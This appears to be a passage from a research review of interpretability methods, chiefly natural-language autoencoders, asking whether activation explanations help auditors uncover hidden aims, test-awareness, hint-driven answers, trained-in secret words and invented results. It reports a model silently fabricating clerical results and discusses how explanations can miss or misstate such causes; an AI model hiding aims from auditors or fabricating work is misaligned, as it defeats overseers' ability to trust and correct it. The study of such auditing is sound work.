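*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. One is to work out $P$ (at least one input is 1) and $Q$ (both are 1), then return 1 if $P$ is true and $Q$ is false.

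The test, called an interchange intervention, copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another. For inputs (1, 1), both $P$ and $Q$ are true, so the answer is 0. Copying $Q$ from a run on (0, 0) makes $Q$ false, and the answer should become 1. If certain neurons hold $Q$, copying their values should change the network's answer in the same way. An explanation passes perfectly if the network gives the predicted answer every time.

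Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, but 159 ways of matching them to parts of the network passed the interchange test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 sub-networks that could compute XOR alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Those interpretations didn't have to pass an interchange test, so the 159 matches are the relevant figure here.

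Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so small networks trained on a single task may exaggerate the problem of multiple matches. Many of the matches might also place the same algorithm in different neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where one model represents the other's variables.

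Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control a model. That may be enough for fixing a known fault. It is less reassuring in an audit for hidden aims, because explanations whose predictions have matched on every test so far could lead to different predictions in an untested situation.

### When the method does the model's work

Large models rarely store a concept in a few separate neurons, so researchers often search for a map that rewrites the model's activations in new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert the result back, and let the model continue. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then passes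 the test for every algorithm that solves it.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every answer can be reached from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the right answer.

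Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia language models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

This became clear when the map failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Linear maps, which can only rotate or stretch the coordinates, did much worse on untrained models, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But a linear map may miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

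Even linear maps can mislead, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. Their example is a false rule of grammar, under which a man "is" but a woman "are". Suppose one number in the activation, $g$, gives the subject's gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman"), and another, $n$, determines the verb, which is plural if $n$ is above zero. Both subjects are singular, with $n=-0.5$. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

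$$u=\frac{g+n}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{n-g}{\sqrt2}.$$

Copying $u$ from "woman" to "man" and turning the axes back changes $n$ from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model outputs "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but this result makes it look as if it does, because the map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output.

They produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a more plausible false explanation in Llama 3.1 8B, about the 1 that people carry when adding two-digit numbers. Without the carry, 27 + 64 would come to 81 instead of 91, and copying one coordinate from a sum with no carry changed the model's answers in this way. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model evidently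 didn't need them, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

It is therefore useful to test removing a direction as well as steering along it. In the reward experiment, researchers could remove the "reward to penalty" direction from Opus's original activation instead of adding to it. If Opus still gave even numbers, it probably hadn't been relying on that direction, even if steering along it worked well.

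### Predicting new cases

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the 2025 theorem. They hold that a system that matches an algorithm under interventions implements it in a minimal sense, even if the map between them is contrived. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if we explain a child's ability to judge whether two faces have the same expression by a general grasp of sameness, the child should also be able to compare two arrows.

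They give three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting it. The comparison of evaluations with ordinary use supports the first condition for Opus's supposed belief that it is being tested. Changing the state would support the second only if it altered Opus's behaviour in the way we would expect from that belief, and not only the NLA's output.

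The third condition suggests a way to distinguish a belief about being tested from a response to exam formatting. A student might paste an exam question into a genuine request for help, and a safety test might look like an ordinary office email. If the state represents exam formatting, it should be stronger for the student's request than for the email. A state that represents the belief should instead change with Opus's other clues about its situation, and when those clues are misleading, Opus should act on the false belief.

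## Can a reader use the explanation to tell true accounts from false ones?

An auditor often has only an explanation and a few competing accounts of what the model is doing. The explanation is useful if it helps the auditor choose the right account, which it can do even if some of its details are wrong. A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help, because a relabelling changes what a reader learns without changing the score.

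### Picking the true account from a lineup

Denamganaï tested this on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with the same lineups of candidates as in the comparison of reconstructors:

1. Take a real conversation between a user and a chatbot, and have the NLA explain the target model's activation near the end of the last reply.
2. Have a language model read the conversation and write a true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asks for, in a sentence or two.
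3. Have the same model edit this account into up to eight fluent rivals, each with one or two false claims. For example, a reality-shifting adventure might become a time-travelling one.
4. Give a reader the explanation and the lineup, but not the conversation, and ask which account the explanation supports. The main reader was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same lineup and an explanation of another conversation.

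The last step provides a baseline. All the rivals are edits of the true account, so a reader might identify the true account by its resemblance to the others, without learning anything from the explanation.

The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, with a tie counting as half. A reader who picks the true account scores 1. With a full lineup of eight rivals, a reader who picks one of them scores 3.5/8, or about 0.44, because the true account ranks below that rival and ties with the other seven. Random guessing averages 0.5.

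With Qwen's explanations, DeepSeek scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 when the explanation belonged to another conversation. As before, the gain is a share of the greatest possible improvement on the baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{0.615-0.563}{1-0.563} = \frac{0.052}{0.437} \approx 12\%.$$

If every lineup had contained eight rivals, these scores would mean that DeepSeek picked the true account 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one. Many lineups were smaller, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

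| What DeepSeek read | Gain with the original true account | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's explanation | 12% | 12.5% |
| Gemma's explanation | 26% | 25% |
| The conversation (Qwen's lineups) | 99.7% | 91.8% |

DeepSeek still gained from the explanations after paraphrasing, so it was using something about the claims and not just their wording. But it gained far less from the explanations than from the conversation.

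The explanations were much better at conveying the gist. When the wrong candidates were true accounts of other conversations, DeepSeek scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. This task is much easier, because a reader who learns that the conversation was about law can reject an account of a cooking question.

The verbalizer may not account for all of the lost detail. Denamganaï trained a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation, then ranked the accounts using that prediction. This gained 17% with the original wording and an insignificant 5% with the paraphrase. Ranking with the true summary gained 81% and 60%, so the method could use the details when they were available. Either the activation lacked many of them or the probe couldn't extract them. If the activation lacked them, an explanation could be faithful to the activation and still not help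 a reader pick the true account from the lineup.

The near-perfect result for the conversation is also partly built in, because Denamganaï kept a rival only if a language model with access to the conversation rejected it.

The samples were small (96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma), and the 95% interval for Qwen's 12% runs from 4.5% to 19.1%. Language models wrote the accounts, filtered them and read the explanations, with no human readers. A different reader, Qwen2.5-72B, got almost the same raw score from Qwen's explanations as DeepSeek (0.605), so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of reader. The filter is harder to trust because, when it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. Denamganaï therefore required it to reject each rival in both orders.

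Denamganaï had predicted this weakness, because NLA training does not require an explanation to rule out rival accounts. But an Activation Oracle, which learns to answer questions about activations and has no reconstruction objective, did no better. DeepSeek gained 19% with the oracle's descriptions of Gemma's activations. This casts some doubt on whether reconstruction training is the main cause. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because the oracle received only a general request to describe the text, which was not among its training questions.

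### Did a hint cause the answer?

The lineups test transcript-level truths, which an auditor could check by reading the conversation. Denamganaï also tested a processing-level truth. The target models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a reader had to judge whether the hint had caused each answer. The models replied with only a single letter, so there was no written reasoning to reveal the cause.

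In one example, the right answer is A, but Qwen2.5-7B answers B when it has no hint. If the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours D, Qwen switches to D. If the professor favours B, Qwen stays with B. The two hinted transcripts look alike because in both the model gives the letter the professor favours. The run without a hint shows that only the hint for D changed the answer. The reader never sees that run, and has to choose between the account that the hint drove the answer and the account that the answer was the model's own.

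This ground truth comes from behaviour. When the professor favours B, the model might still rely on the hint, even though it would have answered B anyway. So the run without a hint shows that the hint didn't change the answer, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model didn't use it.

Denamganaï also had to remove a shortcut. The hints that changed an answer all pointed to wrong options, while the others pointed to the model's original answer, which was usually right. A reader who knew the subject could therefore guess that a hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, this strategy scores 0.82 without any information about the model. Swapping in another prompt's explanation doesn't correct for the shortcut, because the swap also removes the question. So Denamganaï also scored two subsets in which every hint pointed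 to a wrong option, where the shortcut doesn't help.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that mention a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |
| Gain of any reader of the explanations | 8% at most | 8% at most |
| Probe's score on MMLU | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probe's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. On the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, the probe scored 0.84 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96). The activations therefore contained some information about the hint's effect that the explanations didn't convey. The explanations described the question and the fact that an answer was coming, but they didn't even help readers identify which kind of hint the prompt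 contained.

Denamganaï took explanations only from the point just before the model wrote its answer letter, where the probe worked best on Qwen. An explanation taken at the hint might well mention it. But that would only show that the hint was there, which anyone can see from the prompt, and not that it changed the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing designed a different hint test for Qwen3-8B. The model receives 30 questions with a black square marking the right option, then one with the square on a wrong option. They collected 438 cases where the square caused a wrong answer and 438 where the model gave the same wrong answer without it. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged from the explanation at the last square whether the square had caused the wrong answer. An earlier test by the inventors of NLAs also used black squares, but its question was whether the squares marked right answers, which is a fact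 about the text.

The score on this test stayed flat after early training and barely changed with the NLA's design. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general rule, but it used different models, hints and token positions. Fitting a probe to Bazzani and Mossing's 876 cases would show whether the activations lack this information or the NLA's explanations leave it out.

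### Whose knowledge is it?

An explanation can also contain a true fact that the verbalizer supplied from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two older methods have this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt and has a language model continue the text. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

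A typical question in one existing benchmark asks for the currency of a country named in the target model's input. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the input text alone, without any activations. LIT also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has read anything from the target model except its input.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most types of question. A verbalizer could also recover the text internally and base its answer on that, as in the earlier example of "4 * 7 =".

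To separate the two sources of knowledge, they taught the target model facts about invented people that the verbalizer had never seen. These are the results for questions about a person's country of origin:

| Facts the target model learned | Correct from text alone | Correct with LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 36% | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
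| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% |

If LIT's answers had reflected what the target model had learned, shuffling the countries should have mattered less. When the target model had learned shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the fact.

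Li and colleagues got clearer evidence when they reversed the roles and taught invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A method that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero, but LIT's answers matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, because the verbalizer had learned at most ten possible answers to each question. But the target model had never learned of the invented board games, so even a lucky guess that named one had to come from the verbalizer.

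Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and shares most of its knowledge, so the two sources are even harder to separate on ordinary facts. Denamganaï acknowledges that the lineup and hint tests don't separate them.

Bazzani and Mossing's secret-word test uses explanations to tell true accounts from false ones, to some extent. They trained their NLAs on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, then applied them to 20 versions of it that other researchers had each trained to keep a different word secret, such as "snow" or "ship". The verbalizer had no other information about which word belonged to which version, so when it named the right word more often than chance, the information must have come from the activation. One difference from the invented facts may be that the verbalizer had already learned the word "snow" and only had to recognize it.

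### Facts a model can't report by itself

The most favourable evidence concerns facts that a model picks up from a text but doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from NLA explanations than from the text. Bazzani and Mossing chose these attributes because they help predict the next word, although a chatbot probably isn't trained to state them. They also removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

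The evidence for these facts is still in the transcript, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the explanations. The benefit of the explanations therefore depends on the reader's ability. They might help most with a frontier model, if no stronger reader is available to examine the same text.

The comparison also gives the explanations an advantage. For each document, Qwen3-8B received eight explanations of every sampled activation, 32 to 64 in all. Some of the improvement might come from combining so many attempts. Giving Qwen3-8B the same number of summaries written from the text would test this. It would also help show whether the target model had already worked out the attribute or the verbalizer had inferred it from the text it recovered.

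Better reconstruction did not reliably predict which NLA would do best on these tests. The scores for historical period and mathematical technique fell late, so choosing the version with the best reconstruction would have meant accepting worse explanations for those two purposes.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to catch a model inventing information. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because something it needed was missing, and kept the cases where it reliably made up a result without saying so. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of explanations for honest transcripts. These results are encouraging, but they varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare NLA designs. A reader of the transcript might also notice that the model had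 no source for its answer.

### Hidden reasoning steps

Explanations are less reliable at revealing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Gemma-3-27B got 45 of 123 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately. Of the NLA explanations from just before a correct answer, 76% at least hinted at relevant reasoning, but only 16% contained anything like a coherent chain of steps. Before wrong answers, 14% at least hinted at relevant reasoning, and only 1 of 78 contained anything like a coherent chain. Some of the wrong answers may have been guesses, with few steps to reveal.

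The verbalizer could have invented even a coherent chain of reasoning, because it is easier to invent good reasoning for a right answer than for a wrong one. The reconstruction score can't rule this out. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten imitation explanations from the problem statement alone, the best of the ten reconstructed the activation as well as the real explanation did, although a single imitation usually did worse. For variants of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B all reconstructed the activations less accurately than guessing their average would have. A method with errors that large is unlikely to show reliably which numbers a model used in a calculation.

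### Predicting what the model would do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Would this change your answer?* whether explanations help predict how a model will respond to a different prompt. They looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and had an agent investigate its causes by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses for each edit. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B said that the code `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11, and it made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

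Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. A language model estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five queries to an interpretability tool. The table shows how often it rated a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

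| Predictor | Transcript only | With NLA | With SAE | With activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

None of the tools helped, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini perform considerably worse. Opus's result stayed much the same when it was given more tool calls or more token positions per call.

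Reading the explanations changed Opus's answers, mostly by making it more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the explanations that Opus read explicitly named the feature as the cause in only three cases (0.6%). Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the transcript.

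An explanation can be informative in one case and misleading in the next:

- **A helpful case.** Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus thought the surrounding text had caused the mistake. The explanations repeated the idea of preventing optimization but contained nothing specific to that text, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the association. Opus changed its prediction and was right.
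- **A misleading case.** A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations talked about listing famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

xQc is a famous streamer, so the explanations in the second case were plausible. That knowledge might have come from the verbalizer itself, though Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

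Anyone with access to the model could run the edit, but the test is meant as a stand-in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. Failure on the questions that can be checked is a bad sign for the others, but it isn't conclusive, because some internal causes may not correspond to any simple change in the prompt.

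### How far each test reaches

| Test | Level of truth | What success would show | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineups | Transcript | The text conveys specific facts about the input | The activation may lack those facts |
| Hint tests | Processing, judged by behaviour | The text reveals a cause that the transcript doesn't settle | Explanations of other tokens may reveal it |
| Invented facts and secret words | Activation | The text conveys something the verbalizer didn't know | The activation may lack the fact |
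| Attributes a model can't report | Transcript | The text makes a fact easier for a reader to use | A different reader might benefit |
| Hidden reasoning | Processing, judged by plausibility | The text describes steps that could have produced the answer | The model may have guessed |
| Counterfactual prediction | Processing, judged by behaviour | The text adds to what the transcript reveals about causes | Some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit |

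The secret-word results may explain why NLAs helped the automated auditor in Anthropic's test but didn't help Opus in the counterfactual test. A narrow quirk trained into a model often shows up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as "snow" in a discussion of something else. An auditor who notices it has learned something without having to work out cause and effect. But Karvonen and colleagues observe that the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The auditor then has to find out which part mattered, and the explanations rarely show this.

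People also defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four case studies in which the inventors used NLAs this way, including the planned rhyme about the rabbit. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the NLA's explanations, and asked for five possible causes. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour and model. The descriptions may have made guessing easier, because somebody who knew the answers wrote them. Even so, a language model can often supply such hypotheses without an NLA, and the auditor still has to find out which is true.

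## Which training constraints narrow the gap?

The reconstruction reward doesn't favour a true claim over a false one that the reconstructor can decode equally well, so training needs another constraint that does. Researchers have added rewards for the verbalizer, given the reconstructor a different task, and retrained the target model.

### English, but not necessarily true English

The usual recipe already has two constraints, the warm start and the fluency penalty. Suppose for simplicity that the reconstructor is fixed. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the verbalizer that best balances it against the reward $r(h,z)$ writes each explanation with probability

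$$\pi^*(z\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{init}}(z\mid h)\,e^{\,r(h,z)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer after the warm start. If a true claim and a false one earn the same reward, their odds stay where the warm start left them.

A small difference in reward can outweigh those odds. Suppose the true claim starts out nine times as likely as the false one, $\beta$ is 0.01, and the false claim reduces the squared error by 0.05 more than the true one does. The odds of the false claim then rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the probability of the true one falls from 90% to about 6%. Real training rescales the rewards within each group of explanations, so the exact numbers would differ.

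The penalty can even preserve false claims. Zhang and Turner started one NLA from false descriptions, and the penalty then discouraged it from moving away from a verbalizer that had learned to write them. The false descriptions were almost as easy to learn as ordinary ones, with a prediction loss of 1.43 after the warm start, compared with 1.39.

### Asking the reconstructor to remove noise

Flow-NLA, from Lek and colleagues, keeps both constraints but gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and has it predict the noise. The verbalizer's reward is

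$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\big\rVert^2\,d\lambda,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction, $x_\lambda$ the noisy activation and $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. It can therefore reward information that leaves the average activation unchanged, which ordinary reconstruction ignores.

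Most of the useful feedback comes from intermediate noise levels. If the noised copy is nearly clean, the reconstructor hardly needs the text, and if it is pure noise, the task reduces to ordinary reconstruction. About 96% of the variance used to rank competing explanations came from $\lambda$ between −4 and 4.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own runs of the standard recipe on three target models:

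| Target model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in those claims | Writing defects per explanation | Text properties identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
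| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The share of supported claims rose from 16% to 28% for Qwen and from 22% to 39% for Gemma, with little loss of useful information. Apertus did lose some, although only on the test of whether a reader could predict that the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, where its score fell from 73.6 to 69.6. Most claims were still unsupported for all three models. Much of the difference comes from the standard runs getting worse during training, while under Flow-NLA the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start.

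It isn't clear why Flow-NLA helps. Relabelling doesn't change its reward, just as it didn't change the old one, because a reconstructor that reverses the relabelling before reading the explanation will predict the same noise. The theory gives a reason to expect more informative explanations, but not more accurate ones. If strong approval and strong disapproval push an activation in opposite directions, "the writer feels strongly" now earns a reward, but so does a random choice between "approves" and "disapproves", once the reconstructor has learned that either word indicates strong feeling.

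Other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The standard recipe scores each explanation with the current reconstructor, while Flow-NLA uses a running average of recent versions. The two reconstructors also had different warm starts. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in providers and inference limit how much of the result they can attribute to the new reward. The standard recipe's results also vary from run to run, although the improvement on all three models makes chance a less likely explanation. Running the standard reward with the averaged reconstructor would help isolate the cause.

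### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for 50 more rounds, after their initial 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, with a second reward. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text up to the activation, four sampled continuations and a group of competing explanations. It scored each explanation from 1 to 9, checking claims about the text against the text and claims about what comes next against the continuations. Specific true claims raised the score most, and false claims lowered it sharply.

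If $s$ is the judge's score, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.0213\cdot\frac{s-5}{4}.$$

Bazzani and Mossing chose the weight so that the judge would account for about half the variation in reward. They phased it in over the first 25 rounds.

The judge reads the text as ordinary English and doesn't adapt to the verbalizer, so this constraint can penalize relabelling. A verbalizer that wrote "cats" for dogs would lose reward even if its reconstructor decoded the word correctly. In the experiment, checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model fell, but they found no other meaningful decline.

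Supervision throughout training was less useful because it reduced false claims mainly by making the text vaguer and more hedged. For the announcement about Korean classes, the ordinary NLA had named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one wrote "likely university setting". For a list of music genres, the supervised NLA produced phrases such as "Music listing involving release or artist context".

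Some of this vagueness may reflect real uncertainty. Suppose naming the correct university earns one point, naming a wrong one loses one point, and naming none earns nothing. A verbalizer choosing at random among 16 universities would lose 0.875 points on average, so it should leave the name out. But the penalty can also discourage specific claims that are much more accurate than chance but still more likely wrong than right. The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague truths, yet judged vagueness still rose from 3.2 to 3.6 after only 50 rounds.

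*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, describes a simpler check that extracts names, numbers and similar details from an explanation and rewards the share that appears word for word in the source. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the FVE stayed almost the same (0.413 to 0.419). A panel of ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time.

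The steady FVE suggests that explanations can become more truthful without making reconstruction worse. This is more interesting because the false details had helped with reconstruction. Replacing all the specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that only about 2% of specific claims were grounded, but Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the remaining details could have made up for the one that changed.

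An exact match is a weak test of truth, however. "Jake sold the house" would pass if the text said that Jake bought it. A verbalizer could also raise its score by naming fewer things, and the check doesn't cover claims without names or numbers.

### Does truth about the text carry over?

People want NLAs mainly for claims that a judge can't check against the text, so the value of these rewards depends partly on whether honesty about the text carries over to those claims. Cunningham had earlier proposed a similar strategy for autoencoders in general. Where researchers already know what a network must be representing, they would train the code to express it in a preferred form, hoping the code will keep its meaning where nobody knows what the network represents.

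A verbalizer could satisfy the judge by reporting what the activation holds, or by recovering the text from the activation and describing the text. The two reports differ when the target model has misunderstood the text or has an aim that the text doesn't reveal, and those cases matter most to an auditor.

Checking against the text can even favour the wrong verbalizer. If Qwen3-8B had mistakenly placed the Korean event at Berkeley, an explanation that reported this mistake would lose reward. Similarly, Lek and colleagues decided against supervision from the source text because they thought it would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activations alone.

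The loss of sensitivity in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment is consistent with this concern. They measured sensitivity by injecting a concept's direction into the target model while it processed an unrelated document, then checking whether the explanation mentioned the concept. Such a mention would accurately describe the activation, even though the document doesn't support it. The training examples contained no injected concepts, but the verbalizer may still have learned to leave out anything the text didn't support.

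Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. Their NLAs also didn't improve at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, though the activations may lack that information. So there is no good evidence yet that making claims about the text more accurate also makes claims about the model's processing more accurate.

Feedback from the target model's behaviour would address those claims more directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models, which score the responses of other models. It first trains an explainer on examples, then teaches it which explanations to prefer based on how the reward model scores edited responses. The second stage improved all three measures for every reward model and explainer tested. On the test that combined adding and removing a feature, one explainer's predictions succeeded 48.4%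 of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. This feedback is easy to get from a reward model, which can be queried again with an edited response, but a hidden aim may affect behaviour only in situations that nobody has tested.

### Rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on

If most details in an explanation are ungrounded, training could reward the verbalizer for grounded ones. Dingeto tried this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, measuring how much each clause contributed to the reconstruction. One version trained the verbalizer on the best of many generated explanations, and the other used reinforcement learning.

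Both versions increased the reward. But when Dingeto changed individual claims in the finished explanations to test them, the share that was grounded was 2.5% and 2.0%, barely different from 2.1% before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

A better measure of grounding would solve only part of the problem. Rewarding grounding could strengthen a private code, because such a code is grounded even though it is false.

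### Changing the target model

The remaining experiments train the target model, which most NLA research does not change. Dingeto first tried moving the model's activations closer to their reconstructions. This could help because the model would then compute with states that the explanation could describe.

But it is easier for the model to remove information from its activations than to get the explanation to include it. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the reconstructor recovers only the first number, giving (3, 0). The squared distance between them is 4, and the model can reduce it to zero by changing the activation to (3, 0). The reconstruction is then perfect, but the activation has lost the information in the second number.

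In Dingeto's template stories, this kind of training removed readable facts at every strength tested, without changing the model's ability to predict text. Newly fitted probes couldn't recover the facts either, so the facts hadn't just moved to other directions a linear probe could find.

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) is Dingeto's alternative. It attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one layer of the target model and trains them to read chosen facts from its activations. The model and the heads together minimize

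$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text prediction}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}},$$

where $w$ sets the importance of readability. The correct answers for the heads come from the text, not from an explanation or a reconstruction, so the model can't reduce their error by discarding the facts. Dingeto then removes the heads from the evaluation and trains new probes and new NLAs.

This worked well in the template stories. New probes recovered the chosen facts every time, and the model's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs stated these facts correctly almost every time, and an independent reconstructor could use them. All five standard runs had developed a private code, but none of the five main runs did. The explanation for Mia's story now correctly placed her in a forest with a compass.

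It also said that she would find an acorn, although the story has her find a bead. Changing the acorn made no difference to the reconstruction. In one larger check, RECAP reduced the number of false claims about facts mentioned before the activation from 733 in 1,200 to zero. Among 800 claims about later events, which the activation couldn't contain, 698 were false without RECAP and 706 with it. So RECAP makes chosen facts readable, but doesn't train the verbalizer to leave out facts it can't read.

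Results were weaker on Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep readable which of them had occurred in the last 64 tokens:

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score for detecting the chosen words (0.5 is chance) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in explanations that were really in the text | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| Chosen words in the text that the explanations mentioned | 7% | 29% |
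| Share of grounded words minus share of true words | 42 points | 33 points |

The resulting decline in performance was about 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. Many words were still grounded but false (last row), so RECAP did not remove this pattern as it had in the stories. More training for the NLA raised the share of true words to 57% with RECAP and 15% without it. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between what a probe could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

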